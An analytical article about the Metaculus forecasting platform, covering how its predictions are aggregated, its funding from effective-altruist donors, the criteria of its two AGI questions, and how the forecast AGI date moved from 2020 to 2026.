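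The Metaculus Prediction usually did a little better than the community prediction on yes-or-no questions. According to *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, its Brier score over all questions and times was 0.122, compared with 0.127 for the community. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus gives nearly equal scores of 0.107 and 0.108. On AI questions, Metaculus found that the Metaculus Prediction had a clearer advantage on yes-or-no questions (0.182 against 0.207) but did slightly worse on numeric and date questions (a CRPS of 0.103 against 0.096). A staff member said that the community had been overconfident on the worst of these, and that extremizing had increased the overconfidence.

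Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024. Its FAQ gives no reason. One likely explanation is the small and uneven gain. Another possible explanation is that Metaculus had just rewritten the site and published its code, and would have had to rebuild or disclose a proprietary algorithm to keep the second number. The change made little difference to readers of the AGI forecasts, because Metaculus used to hide the Metaculus Prediction until a question closed, and the AGI questions are still open.

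### Would a few good forecasters do better?

If track records carry useful information, a crowd's best forecasters might predict better without the rest. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* tested this on 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each. For each question, it ranked forecasters by their reputation before the question opened, recalculated the community prediction using only the top 5, 10 or up to 30, and compared the result with the prediction from everybody else.

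The top five forecasters did worse than the rest of the crowd. A group of 20 or more did better than the rest on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but on questions with more than 200, no group of up to 30 did better on average. The full crowd almost always beat the selected group. Removing the forecasters with the lowest reputations made the community prediction slightly worse. Those forecasters may have been newcomers rather than bad forecasters, since new users started with a negative score, or their forecasts may have contained information that the others lacked.

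The study scored forecasts over a question's whole life, which gives the crowd an advantage. A large crowd always has somebody who has updated recently, whereas ten good forecasters may all have last looked at the question months ago. One commenter thought these outdated forecasts could explain the entire result. A paid panel that met regularly might do much better than ten volunteers picked from a database, so we can't infer much from the study about Metaculus' Pro Forecasters.

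In the same study, the Metaculus Prediction outperformed the other methods in most comparisons, though its advantage was perhaps smaller on the most popular questions. Giving good forecasters extra weight while still counting everyone else seems to work better than counting only some forecasters.

### How much a bigger crowd helps

A combined forecast is hard for an individual to beat. Metaculus reports that the community prediction finished in the 99.5th percentile of the ACX forecasting contest in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024. The number of forecasters a crowd needs is less obvious.

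Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examined 626 yes-or-no questions that resolved within a year in *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality*. Dillon used the community prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life, before late news could make the answer obvious. Each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score about 0.012 lower. The 95% confidence interval ran from an improvement of 0.026 to a worsening of 0.002, so it narrowly includes no effect. If the estimate is right, going from 8 forecasters to 128 would improve the score by 0.048, about the difference between perfectly calibrated forecasts of 73% and 82%.

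Popular questions might be easier, so Dillon also followed individual questions as more people forecast on them. Across 163 questions, the average Brier score fell from 0.236 with two forecasters to 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. Some of that improvement must come from later forecasters having seen more news. Dillon concluded that a forecast from ten people deserves nearly as much trust as one from thirty.

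Later forecasters may copy the number on the screen, which could explain the slow gains after the first ten forecasters. If many do, the spread of forecasts should shrink as more people join. Dillon found that the middle half of forecasts still spanned about 21 percentage points as the number of forecasters rose from 8 to 32. This is evidence against copying becoming more common, but a constant share of copiers could have produced the same pattern.

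A Metaculus employee writing as nikos (2023) used individual forecasts to run a better test in *More Is Probably More*. For each question with at least 150 early forecasters, nikos drew thousands of random groups of different sizes and calculated the community prediction each would have produced. Larger groups scored better on average, and scores kept improving past 100 people. Scores also became much more consistent as groups grew to about 30 people. But small random groups often left out the newest forecasts, so nikos thought the test somewhat exaggerated the benefit of larger groups.

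Shared errors would also explain why the gains slow down. If individual errors have variance σ² and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the error in a simple average of n people is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.3, for example, the variance of the average forecast's error is 0.37σ² for ten people, 0.32σ² for thirty and 0.30σ² for 1,900. Adding people reduces the effect of errors peculiar to each person but not of the ones they share. The correlation could well be higher on a question about AGI than on one about next month's unemployment figures, because forecasters read many of the same arguments about AGI and have no past arrivals of it to learn from.

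Dillon and nikos studied only yes-or-no questions, mostly short-term ones, so their estimates may not carry over to forecasts of dates decades away. nikos also drew the random groups in his test from people who had already chosen to forecast on the question, whereas publicity brings in newcomers who may know less than the existing forecasters or make different mistakes. Newcomers who make different mistakes can improve a combined forecast even if their own forecasts are no better than average.

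## Ties to effective altruism and the rationalist community

Metaculus gets much of its money and many of its questions and readers from two overlapping communities, effective altruism (EA) and the rationalist community. This matters because a crowd's forecast is less reliable if its members share the same errors. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some give to malaria or animal charities, while others worry most about disasters that could end civilization, including ones caused by AI. The rationalist community grew up around the website LessWrong and the blogs of Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist. Its members try to reason more accurately, often by putting probabilities on their beliefs.

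### People

Aguirre started Metaculus at the same time as the Future of Life Institute, and he told Filan that by 2025 he was running the institute almost full-time. In 2015, the institute funded some of the first research grants in technical AI safety. In early 2023, it published an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Aguirre said in the interview that he still wanted AGI development to stop until society had a better way to manage the risks.

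One of Metaculus' founders leads a campaign that looks more urgent the sooner people expect AGI. He has little influence over the community prediction, which gives a founder's forecasts no extra weight. A founder would have more influence over the choice and wording of questions.

Metaculus has also recruited staff through the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where it advertised senior jobs, including one leading its work on AI. A later chief technology officer, who signed as Dan, credited an earlier hiring post on the forum with helping him get the job, and told readers that the company was "well funded by Open Philanthropy". Tamay Besiroglu moved in the other direction. He announced two of Metaculus' prize competitions in 2020 and went on to co-found Epoch AI, a research institute that Open Philanthropy also funded. These examples don't show what share of Metaculus' staff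 came from EA.

### Money

Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), the largest grant-maker associated with effective altruism, lists five awards to Metaculus worth about $11.9 million in total. Metaculus also received smaller amounts from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects useful to the movement, and the FTX Future Fund, a charity that depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and collapsed with it in November 2022.

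| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $100,000 | Forecasting the future of machine learning |
| 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $308,043 | Salaries, question writing and prizes |
| May 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $5,500,000 | Improving the platform and services |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | About $20,000 | Forecasts of human progress over a century |
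| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $3,000,000 | Improving the platform |
| April 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2,750,000 | Improving the platform |
| 2024 or later | Open Philanthropy | $532,400 | Tournaments comparing language models with people |

These awards total about $12.2 million, 97% of it from Open Philanthropy. Metaculus had about 25 employees in 2023, so that year's $3 million platform grant came to about $120,000 per employee. This is only a rough guide, because Metaculus also has paying partners, but it suggests that Open Philanthropy was covering a large part of the company's costs.

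The FTX figure is the least certain. Metaculus confirmed the grant in a report on the project and described prizes of $8,000, $8,000 and $4,000, which add up to the usually quoted $20,000. But about 20 Pro Forecasters also worked on the project, so the full grant may have been larger.

The EA Infrastructure Fund gave Metaculus two grants, of $234,543 and $73,500, according to *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021). Michael Aird, the fund manager who assessed them, was working with Metaculus on a forecasting tournament at the time. He didn't vote on the application, but he gathered the information and gave the other managers his thoughts. The fund disclosed all this, but Aird's two roles show how small the effective altruist forecasting community was in 2021.

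Metaculus can no longer rely on such donors as much. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, though it still makes some forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI. Forecasting projects that apply to Coefficient Giving presumably have a better chance if they are about AI, which could tie forecasting more closely to AI.

Between January 2023 and August 2025, Metaculus users donated $21,966 of their prize winnings to funds and charities popular with effective altruists. The recipients included the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made two small grants to Metaculus.

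### Who chose the questions

AI, biosecurity and nuclear war, three of Metaculus' four focus areas, are also the main worries of effective altruists who work on catastrophes. Open Philanthropy hoped its $5.5 million would help people plan for "extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens". The founders and funders probably shared these concerns before they met, so the money is unlikely to have set the agenda. Aguirre was already writing about engineered viruses and hostile superintelligence in January 2016, more than three years before Open Philanthropy's first award.

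Metaculus' organised work on AI also began before that award. In February 2019, *AI Fermi Prize Round 1 winners* (jacobklagerros, 2019) announced the results of an early prize round. In late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus ran a series of AI questions on a separate part of the site and never published them on the main one. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that the forecasters for this series were a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts.

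Open Philanthropy commissioned a much larger set of AI forecasts in 2019. It had 111 questions, and Hypermind, another forecasting company, ran the same ones in parallel. They covered four subjects:

- scores on standard AI tests
- computing power
- the number of research papers in various subfields
- economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies

Metaculus introduced a prize tournament on AI forecasting in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020). The people it named on the tournament's page included Miles Brundage of OpenAI and Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre with close ties to effective altruism. It also named Saurabh Mishra, who managed Stanford's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics about AI, and Metaculus co-founder Max Wainwright, who was by then an AI safety researcher at OpenAI.

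The smaller grants provide the clearest evidence that donors shaped the questions. The EA Infrastructure Fund paid for a year of an "EA Question Author", whose likely duties included helping pick tournament topics, writing questions relevant to EA, and keeping in touch with EA organisations. For the FTX project, the funders helped Metaculus and the statistics site Our World in Data choose what to forecast, and one criterion was relevance to EA and to longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should be a priority. The resulting list was still broad, including chickens slaughtered for meat and the size of nuclear stockpiles, but also UN peacekeeping missions and the share of people living where same-sex marriage is legal.

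*Long list of AI questions* recommended that Open Philanthropy feed AI questions into forecasting platforms. In January 2024, Metaculus opened a series built on questions from the consultancy Arb Research, which it described in *Future of AI* (2024). The series fits the recommendation, but that doesn't prove the recommendation led to it.

The two famous AGI questions, which opened in January and August 2020, were not part of any of these commissions. Open Philanthropy had given Metaculus $100,000 by then, and the multimillion-dollar grants were about two years away. Donors may have kept the site running while it hosted these questions, but the large grants came too late to influence their wording.

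Metaculus now also publishes indexes, which combine several questions into one measure. The three indexes it displays contain 69 questions, of which 29 are about AI and 40 are about threats to American democracy, a subject few people would associate with effective altruism. By contrast, Metaculus' *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) is closely tied to the movement. It asked for forecasts of part of the budget of the site's main donor, and the 14 people who responded gave a median of $38 million for 2025.

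### Readers and contests

Writers on the EA Forum and LessWrong can embed live Metaculus graphs in their posts, so readers can see the current forecast alongside the argument it supports. Metaculus staff use the two forums to publish results and ask for advice. In the EA Forum post *Predictions as Public Works Project*, Chevalier said that a forecast is no use if the question is wrong, and that Metaculus therefore had to work closely with the people who want the answers. By that standard, a funder who helps write the questions is doing what Metaculus asked for.

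Alexander has a large readership among rationalists, and Metaculus hosts a yearly forecasting contest with his blog, Astral Codex Ten. His readers suggested every question in the latest contest, according to *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*. The questions covered American politics, AI, international affairs and culture, and the prizes totaled $10,000. Anyone could enter, though the blog's readers were more likely to hear about it. Alexander has also pointed to Metaculus's limits. In November 2026, he argued that AI forecasters were solving problems that had long limited both Metaculus and prediction markets.

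### A public good or a closed circle

One way to see these ties is that effective altruists paid for something useful that nobody else would have funded. Anyone can read the forecasts for free, so Metaculus can't easily charge for them. Even within EA, this kind of work has been hard to fund, according to *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, a notice about a small organisation that also worked on forecasting.

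A former number-one forecaster on Manifold, another forecasting site, disagreed in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. The critic estimated that EA donors had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting with little benefit, and argued that the market would have paid for platforms anyway. Kalshi and Polymarket have each raised billions of dollars, but the critic complained that their customers mostly bet on things like basketball statistics and whether bitcoin will rise in the next five minutes. That weakens the argument, because it suggests commercial money doesn't go to the slow, obscure questions that Open Philanthropy wanted answered.

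The public-good argument is stronger for the Metaculus site than for its forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Volunteers make those forecasts for free and had begun doing so before the large grants arrived. Donors mainly paid for the staff and software that keep the questions running.

A less generous view is that effective altruists and rationalists chose the questions, supplied the forecasters, and then cited the answers as if they came from outsiders. There is good evidence that they chose some of the questions, though not the two on AGI. Choosing the questions determines which dangers have a Metaculus forecast that people can cite, even though it doesn't determine what the forecast is.

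There is also good evidence that people in these communities use the forecasts. Aguirre told Filan that many people in the AI community take the AGI forecast seriously, partly because of the site's track record and partly because it collects the views of "the right sort of people". The second reason is weak if readers think forecasters are the right sort because they already share the readers' views.

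It is a reasonable guess that these communities also supply most of the forecasters, based on where Metaculus advertises, hires and runs contests. But it is easier to document that forecasters share the communities' outlook than that they belong to them. In its report on the FTX project, Metaculus said that its users often consider existential risks and a possible "singularity" (runaway technological change), and that most forecasts from other sources are more conservative because they leave these out. Metaculus presented this as an advantage, and it may be one, but it also means that the crowd starts with assumptions many other people don't share.

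A dispute under the Manifold forecaster's post shows how hard it is to get an outside opinion on the importance of forecasting. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, declared an interest and replied that forecasts of AI timelines influence many people's careers. Another commenter called the case for forecasting circular, because the people who vouch for its importance mostly work in the field or close to it. The chief executive also said that much of the best evidence was confidential.

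Open Philanthropy did at least publish Prieto's finding, on its website, that the forecasts it had commissioned only narrowly beat chance. A donor that simply wanted its views confirmed would have had little reason to publish that.

The main risk for readers is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after 2035, then reads an essay whose evidence raises the odds of the earlier period to 3 to 1, or 75%. They then learn that Metaculus forecasters also favour the earlier period. If the forecasters reached that view independently, on equally strong evidence, the odds should rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. If they got it from the same essay, the reader has no new evidence and should stay at 75%. The right figure is probably between the two, since Metaculus users read much of the same material as AI safety researchers but also argue with it and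 add evidence of their own.

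## How Metaculus defines artificial general intelligence

Metaculus has two well-known AGI questions, each with its own list of four tests. Neither has resolved. Metaculus still showed an estimate for the general AI question in early December 2026, and the weakly general AI question was open in the second half of that year, with a median date in September 2027.

### The weakly general AI question

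Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), an earlier version of the question, states that a typical college-educated person should find all four of the easier tests simple.

| Test | What the system must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass as human in a test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Disputed |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% | Very probably met |
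| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of students, working from images of the exam pages | Met |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Learn to explore all 24 rooms of this Atari game within 100 hours of play | No known demonstration |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers need common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, credited GPT-3 with passing this test, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). That was slightly generous, since OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reports scores of just under 90% on the original schemas and less than 80% on WinoGrande, the larger set that Metaculus mentions as an example. But language models have improved so much since 2020 that the newest ones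 would very probably pass.

The SAT is an American college entrance exam, and its 75th percentile score in mathematics was 600 out of 800 in 2016. Mollick credited GPT-4 with meeting this requirement, and current models far exceed it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

On Mollick's list from February 2026, the only remaining requirement was the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player explores an underground maze, collecting keys and avoiding traps. The game is notoriously hard for learning programs because points are rare, so a program that starts by pressing buttons at random gets almost no feedback. In 2018 an OpenAI program occasionally found all 24 rooms, but it had practised for far more than 100 hours.

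A current model might well learn Montezuma's Revenge within the 100-hour limit. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI systems have to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But Montezuma's Revenge also requires well-timed jumps, which could be difficult for a model that thinks for several seconds before each move. It is also unclear what counts as learning the game. The 100-hour limit covers only play, and a language model has probably already read several guides to the maze.

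### What the Loebner Prize leaves open

The Loebner Prize, launched in 1990, was an annual contest in which judges exchanged text messages with a program and a person at the same time and tried to tell which was which. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called it a publicity stunt. The most human-like program won a prize each year, but no program ever won the silver medal. To win it, a program had to convince judges that the human was the AI, according to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*. The contest last ran in 2019, in a very different format.

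Five people forecast on Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), with a median of July 2031, but the administrators resolved it as Ambiguous in March 2025 because the prize was defunct. The weakly general AI question has survived because it only requires a test "of the type" that would win silver, though somebody now has to decide what that type of test was.

Metaculus administrators noticed in old transcripts from the contest that judges had asked the programs Winograd schema questions. They inferred that the judges knew something about AI and were trying to expose the machine, so the administrators interpreted the criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 post, argued that this made it the hardest of the four tests because it is the only one with an opponent. Unlike a fixed exam,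 a judge can change tactics when a system is well prepared.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) is the best-known evidence that AI has passed the Turing test. Participants chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was human. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a humanlike persona. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

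The silver standard seems to be met if taken literally, since everyone who picked GPT-4.5 as the human also picked the human as the AI. It probably isn't met on the administrators' interpretation, because Jones and Bergen's participants were ordinary people rather than experts on how chatbots fail, and they had only five minutes to investigate.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) similarly criticized earlier experiments, including one by Jones and Bergen, for using a very simple version of the test, on which humans don't do well. It also pointed out that a machine should never score above 50%, because judges facing a perfect imitation could only guess. By that reasoning, GPT-4.5's 73% suggests that the judges were relying on bad clues, such as a chatty style they associated with humans.

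A Finnish experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), found that the result also holds outside English. The researchers had expected Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final answers were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. That is about what guessing would produce, and the model met the pass mark set in advance. With so few games, though, the true accuracy of judges who reached a decision could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds, and accuracy near two-thirds would mean that they could detect some difference between the model and a person.

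The criteria link to a separate Metaculus question on this test, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* The community prediction from 791 forecasters was 60%. By December 2024, the question had closed but had not been resolved.

Commercial chatbots can also fail the test for reasons unrelated to intelligence. If a judge asks one how to make a chemical weapon, a stiff lecture about safety will give it away. It can also give itself away by knowing too much or answering too fast. Developers could remove these habits, but they have little commercial reason to build a chatbot that hides that it is a machine. The technology could therefore be good enough years before anyone builds a system that passes.

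### The general AI question

The harder question drops the "typical college-educated" standard and only requires that at least some humans can complete each test.

| Test | What the system must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Pass as human for two hours, using text, images and audio, while judges try to unmask it | No known pass |
| Robotics | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions | No known demonstration |
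| Knowledge | Average at least 90% on a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | Met |
| Programming | Solve at least 90% of interview-level problems on the first attempt | Probably within reach, but little published evidence |

This version of the Turing test avoids the Loebner problem by describing the test itself. The judges are instructed to ask interesting and difficult questions that favour the human participants. A single pass is enough if the administrators think the test was well designed. Jones and Bergen's result falls far short of settling the question because their conversations were text-only and one twenty-fourth as long.

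The car is a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, which raced in Formula One in 1979. Assembling something equivalent also counts. The developers may give the system whatever robot arms it needs, so the test mainly measures how well it controls them. General-purpose models have recently become much better at controlling robots. The newsletter Import AI (2026) described two trials by Anthropic with a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks at all, and people working with its help took 181 minutes. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one of the tasks on its own in under ten minutes.

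The task it failed, repositioning a ball, is also the one most like assembling the model car. Fitting small parts together requires far more precision than steering a robot across a room, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Still, the speed of the improvement is a reason not to assume that assembling the car is decades away.

The knowledge test is MMLU, an exam created by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Its subjects range from school mathematics to professional law. Google reported an average score of 90.0% for its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023, and later models have scored higher.

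The programming problems come from APPS, another collection by Hendrycks and colleagues. A solution must pass every check, and the system gets only one attempt at each problem. The limit matters because a system that solves a problem 60% of the time would have a 99% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts.

Recent scores on APPS are scarce because AI developers have mostly moved on to longer and harder programming tests. By July 2026, Import AI was reporting on AI systems that complete week-long programming tasks, so interview problems should be well within their abilities. A system could still score below 90% if some of the automatic checks in APPS are faulty.

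### One system, and who decides

Both questions require a "unified" system. This requirement is meant to exclude a set of specialised programs joined together. The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while it builds the car.

The rule also means that nobody can combine different models' achievements. Mollick's three passes came from three systems: GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 for the SAT. A newer model could very likely pass all three tests, but someone would have to show it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) raised the same issue about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had just announced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had produced it, and Astra had only formalized and checked it.

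A developer could get around the rule by training one language model further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The model would count as unified because the same network would do all the tasks and could talk about them. But the extra training might not improve it at anything else, and could even make it worse at unrelated tasks.

The general AI question can resolve in three ways:

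- a direct demonstration that one system passes all four tests
- a "confident credible statement" by the developers that it can
- a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses

The weakly general AI question can resolve in the first two ways, and the same kind of vote settles disagreements about whether a system qualifies.

Metaculus lists the author of the weakly general AI question as "Anthony", who is almost certainly Aguirre. He would cast one of the three votes and choose the two experts who cast the others, on a subject he campaigns about. His choice of experts could decide the result, because well-informed people disagree about whether AI has passed a Loebner-type Turing test. The rules require him to choose in good faith, and there is no reason to expect otherwise.

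Developers' statements count only if they are about these tests. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived." AGI Society noted that neither of them gave a definition or a test, so their statements don't settle either question. If OpenAI announced that Astra could pass all four of the easier tests, Metaculus could accept the announcement without a demonstration.

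The answer to either question is the date when someone first publicly described the successful system and its capabilities, even if the judgement comes later. If researchers show in 2027 that GPT-6 Astra can pass all four of the easier tests, the administrators could decide that weakly general AI arrived in September 2026, when the model was first publicly described. The event might therefore have already happened while the question is still open.

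### Changes to the wording

Despite its policy on open questions, Metaculus has changed the wording of both questions. The first originally used its four tests to define "an artificial general intelligence". Metaculus later changed the term to "weakly general AI" and kept the same kinds of tests. The new name is more accurate, since few people would call a system AGI for passing a school mathematics exam and exploring an Atari game. But the earliest forecasts, and any articles that quoted them, were about something labelled AGI.

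The SAT test also used to exclude any system trained on ten or more SAT exams. Outsiders had no good way to check this, because developers rarely publish their training data. Models also learn from so much of the internet that most training sets probably contain more than ten, so a strict reading of the limit could have kept the question open long after AI had mastered school mathematics. Metaculus eventually removed the limit.

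The general AI question once required a system to score at least 75% in every subject of the knowledge exam and 90% on average. The 75% minimum was gone by March 2026, according to a copy of the question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. Metaculus may have removed it because the exam contains mistakes. The virology section has so many wrong or unclear answers that a system could know the subject well and still score below 75%.

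Removing these two conditions made both questions slightly easier to resolve. The effect on the forecasts was probably small, because forecasters had more reason to worry about the conditions involving the Turing tests, the Atari game and the car. Still, forecasts made in 2021 and 2026 are for slightly different questions.

### Too strict or too loose?

If an AI system could do nearly all the work of accountants, lawyers, programmers and managers but couldn't assemble the model car, the general AI question would stay open, perhaps through one of the largest economic changes in history. Critics who think the definition is too strict have this kind of case in mind. A system that can do office work at scale could also do a lot of damage, so people who follow the question for warning of danger might get it too late.

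The case is still hypothetical, though less so than in 2020. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as handling "the most demanding professional work", but the scores AGI Society collected are uneven. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

The robotics test has a reasonable defence. Much of the world's work is manual, and a system that can't do any of it doesn't match people across most kinds of work. Controlling hands is also a mental skill, and developers can supply the hands for the test. AI that could do most office work could also do much of the research needed to improve robots, so it might pass the test soon afterwards. How soon is hard to say, because building robots and testing them in the physical world takes time even with unlimited research help.

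Longterm Wiki summarizes a LessWrong analysis warning that a system could pass all four tests without being able to act independently enough to replace human workers. This is easy to imagine because an exam question takes minutes and the Turing test takes two hours. Building the car would take longer, but the system would have instructions for every step. An employee, by contrast, has to keep track of projects for months, notice when a plan has gone wrong and work out what the boss wants.

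A Manifold market on the same worry, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance at 76% that the system that resolves the general AI question won't be general enough to be called AGI. Only a handful of people had traded on it, using play money, and its resolution depends on its creator's opinion, so it is better evidence that the complaint exists than that the complaint is right.

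One alternative is the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's proposal to judge AI directly by whether it can do the jobs that people are paid to do. This would deal with both hard cases much better, because a system that could do only office jobs would pass for those jobs and fail for the rest. But it would be slow and expensive, and people would argue over which jobs to include and how well the AI had done them. Metaculus' tests are appealing because someone could run most of them in a day.

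The definition can be both too strict and too loose. A system has to pass all four tests, so it doesn't meet the definition until it passes the hardest one. Suppose a forecaster is certain that AI will pass the knowledge and programming tests by 2030, and thinks it has an 80% chance of passing the Turing test and a 50% chance of passing the car test by then. If the last two are independent, the chance of passing all four is 40%. If passing one makes passing the other more likely, the chance could be as high as 50%. In this example, making the knowledge test easier would not change the forecast, while removing the car test would raise it to 80%.

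This makes the published date hard to use for other purposes. Readers should probably expect AI to transform office work before that date and to be able to replace nearly every worker only after it.

This assumes that forecasters are answering the question as written, but some may have their own idea of AGI in mind. In early December 2026, the Metaculus page for the general AI question displayed a dozen "key factors" that might change the date, including a war over Taiwan, a loss of funding for AI companies and progress on making AI safe. None mentioned the Turing test or the model car. This is only weak evidence, because a war or a funding crisis would also delay a robot that builds model cars. But if forecasters were mainly thinking about the four tests, one would expect at least one factor about robots.

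### Matthew Barnett's alternative

Matthew Barnett, who researches when advanced AI might arrive, came to think the existing definition was out of date. He wrote a new Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?*, which opened in July 2022. It drops the exams and the robot and relies on a single, much harder Turing test.

Barnett defined each word in the title. A "long" test has at least two consecutive hours of conversation. In an "informed" test, the judges and the human participants are all experts on current AI systems and how they fail. In an "adversarial" test, the judges do their best to identify the AI and the human participants do their best to show that they are human. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

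The pass mark is more lenient than it sounds. The AI only has to seem more human than one of the five human participants to half the judges. If each judge names one suspect out of the six, about one judge in six would name a perfect imitation, but the AI can pass even if half the judges name it, which is three times as often. Barnett presumably wanted to avoid failing an AI for small slips, and expert judges with two hours to spend are much harder to fool than Jones and Bergen's participants.

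This question avoids several problems with the other two. It doesn't depend on a defunct prize, and it requires expert judges, which prevents disputes about how well informed they were. The exams are largely unnecessary, since a judge with two hours can ask about law, mathematics or anything else. A system that could do office work but not build the car could pass.

Two hours of conversation reveal little about how someone would handle a six-month project, so a system that can't hold a job might still pass the Turing test. A chatbot could also fail because its refusal of certain requests shows that it is a machine. To run the test, someone has to find a group of AI experts willing to spend at least two hours talking to each contestant. The question resolves when a credible document reports a pass, so the date depends partly on when someone funds the experiment.

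Manifold's *AGI When?* market uses similar criteria. After Jones and Bergen published their results, one trader pointed out that the study's conversations had lasted only five minutes, while the market required two hours. The trader still took the study as strong evidence that a full pass was near.

By October 2025, Barnett's question had an estimate of May 2029 and 175 forecasters, about a tenth as many as the general AI question.

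## How the forecast date of AGI moved from 2020 to 2026

In early 2020, when the weakly general AI question was new, its median date was about 2050. In the second half of 2026, it was September 2027. The date moved about 18 years earlier in 2020, 15 years later in 2021, and sharply earlier again in 2022. From the start of 2025 to the middle of 2026, it stayed about two years in the future.

The table shows median dates for both questions, with quartiles in brackets where they are known. The older figures survive because people wrote them down at the time. Some come from *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a post on Alexander's blog, and *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022), whose author kept a diary of the forecast date. Others come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, an article from spring 2023. Most figures since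 2025 come from Metaculus itself or from copies of its pages at Longterm Wiki.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Not yet open |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – |
| February 2021 | 2036 (2029–2059) | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| Spring 2022, before the fall | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| July 2022 | March 2029 | June 2036 |
| September 2022 | – | July 2043 |
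| December 2022 | October 2027 | – |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| January–February 2025 | December 2026 (Sep 2025–Oct 2029) | April 2030 (Oct 2026–Apr 2038) |
| August 2025 | April 2027 (Jan 2026–Jun 2030) | – |
| 28 October 2025 | September 2027 (Apr 2026–May 2031) | – |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (Oct 2028–Jun 2045) |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 |
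| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 (Nov 2026–Mar 2032) | February 2033 (Mar 2029–Jun 2041) |
| Between late July and late October 2026 | September 2027 (Sep 2026–Nov 2029) | November 2030 (Mar 2028–Oct 2036) |
| Early December 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 |

### Down and up again, 2020–2021

The first fall deserves the least attention, because only about 20 people had forecast when the median was 2050. Greg Colbourn, replying to Leong (2022) in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, noted that the date reached a low of 2032 in August 2020 and a high of 2047 by October 2021. OpenAI had published GPT-3 in May 2020, which may explain the low. Colbourn wondered whether the date rose because people were disappointed that no GPT-4 had followed.

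Forecasters were very unsure in this period. In February 2021, they gave about a 10% chance that weakly general AI would arrive within a few years and another 10% that it would take more than a century. The middle half of the probability was spread over the 30 years from 2029 to 2059, an average of less than two percentage points per year. When probability is spread that thinly, moving ten points from the late years to the early ones can bring the median forward by about six years, which accounts for some of the later large shifts in the forecast date.

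### The fall of 2022 and 2023

Most of the fall in AGI forecasts on the weakly general question happened more than seven months before ChatGPT came out, though many people associate the fall with ChatGPT.

| Period | AI news | Weakly general median | Years earlier |
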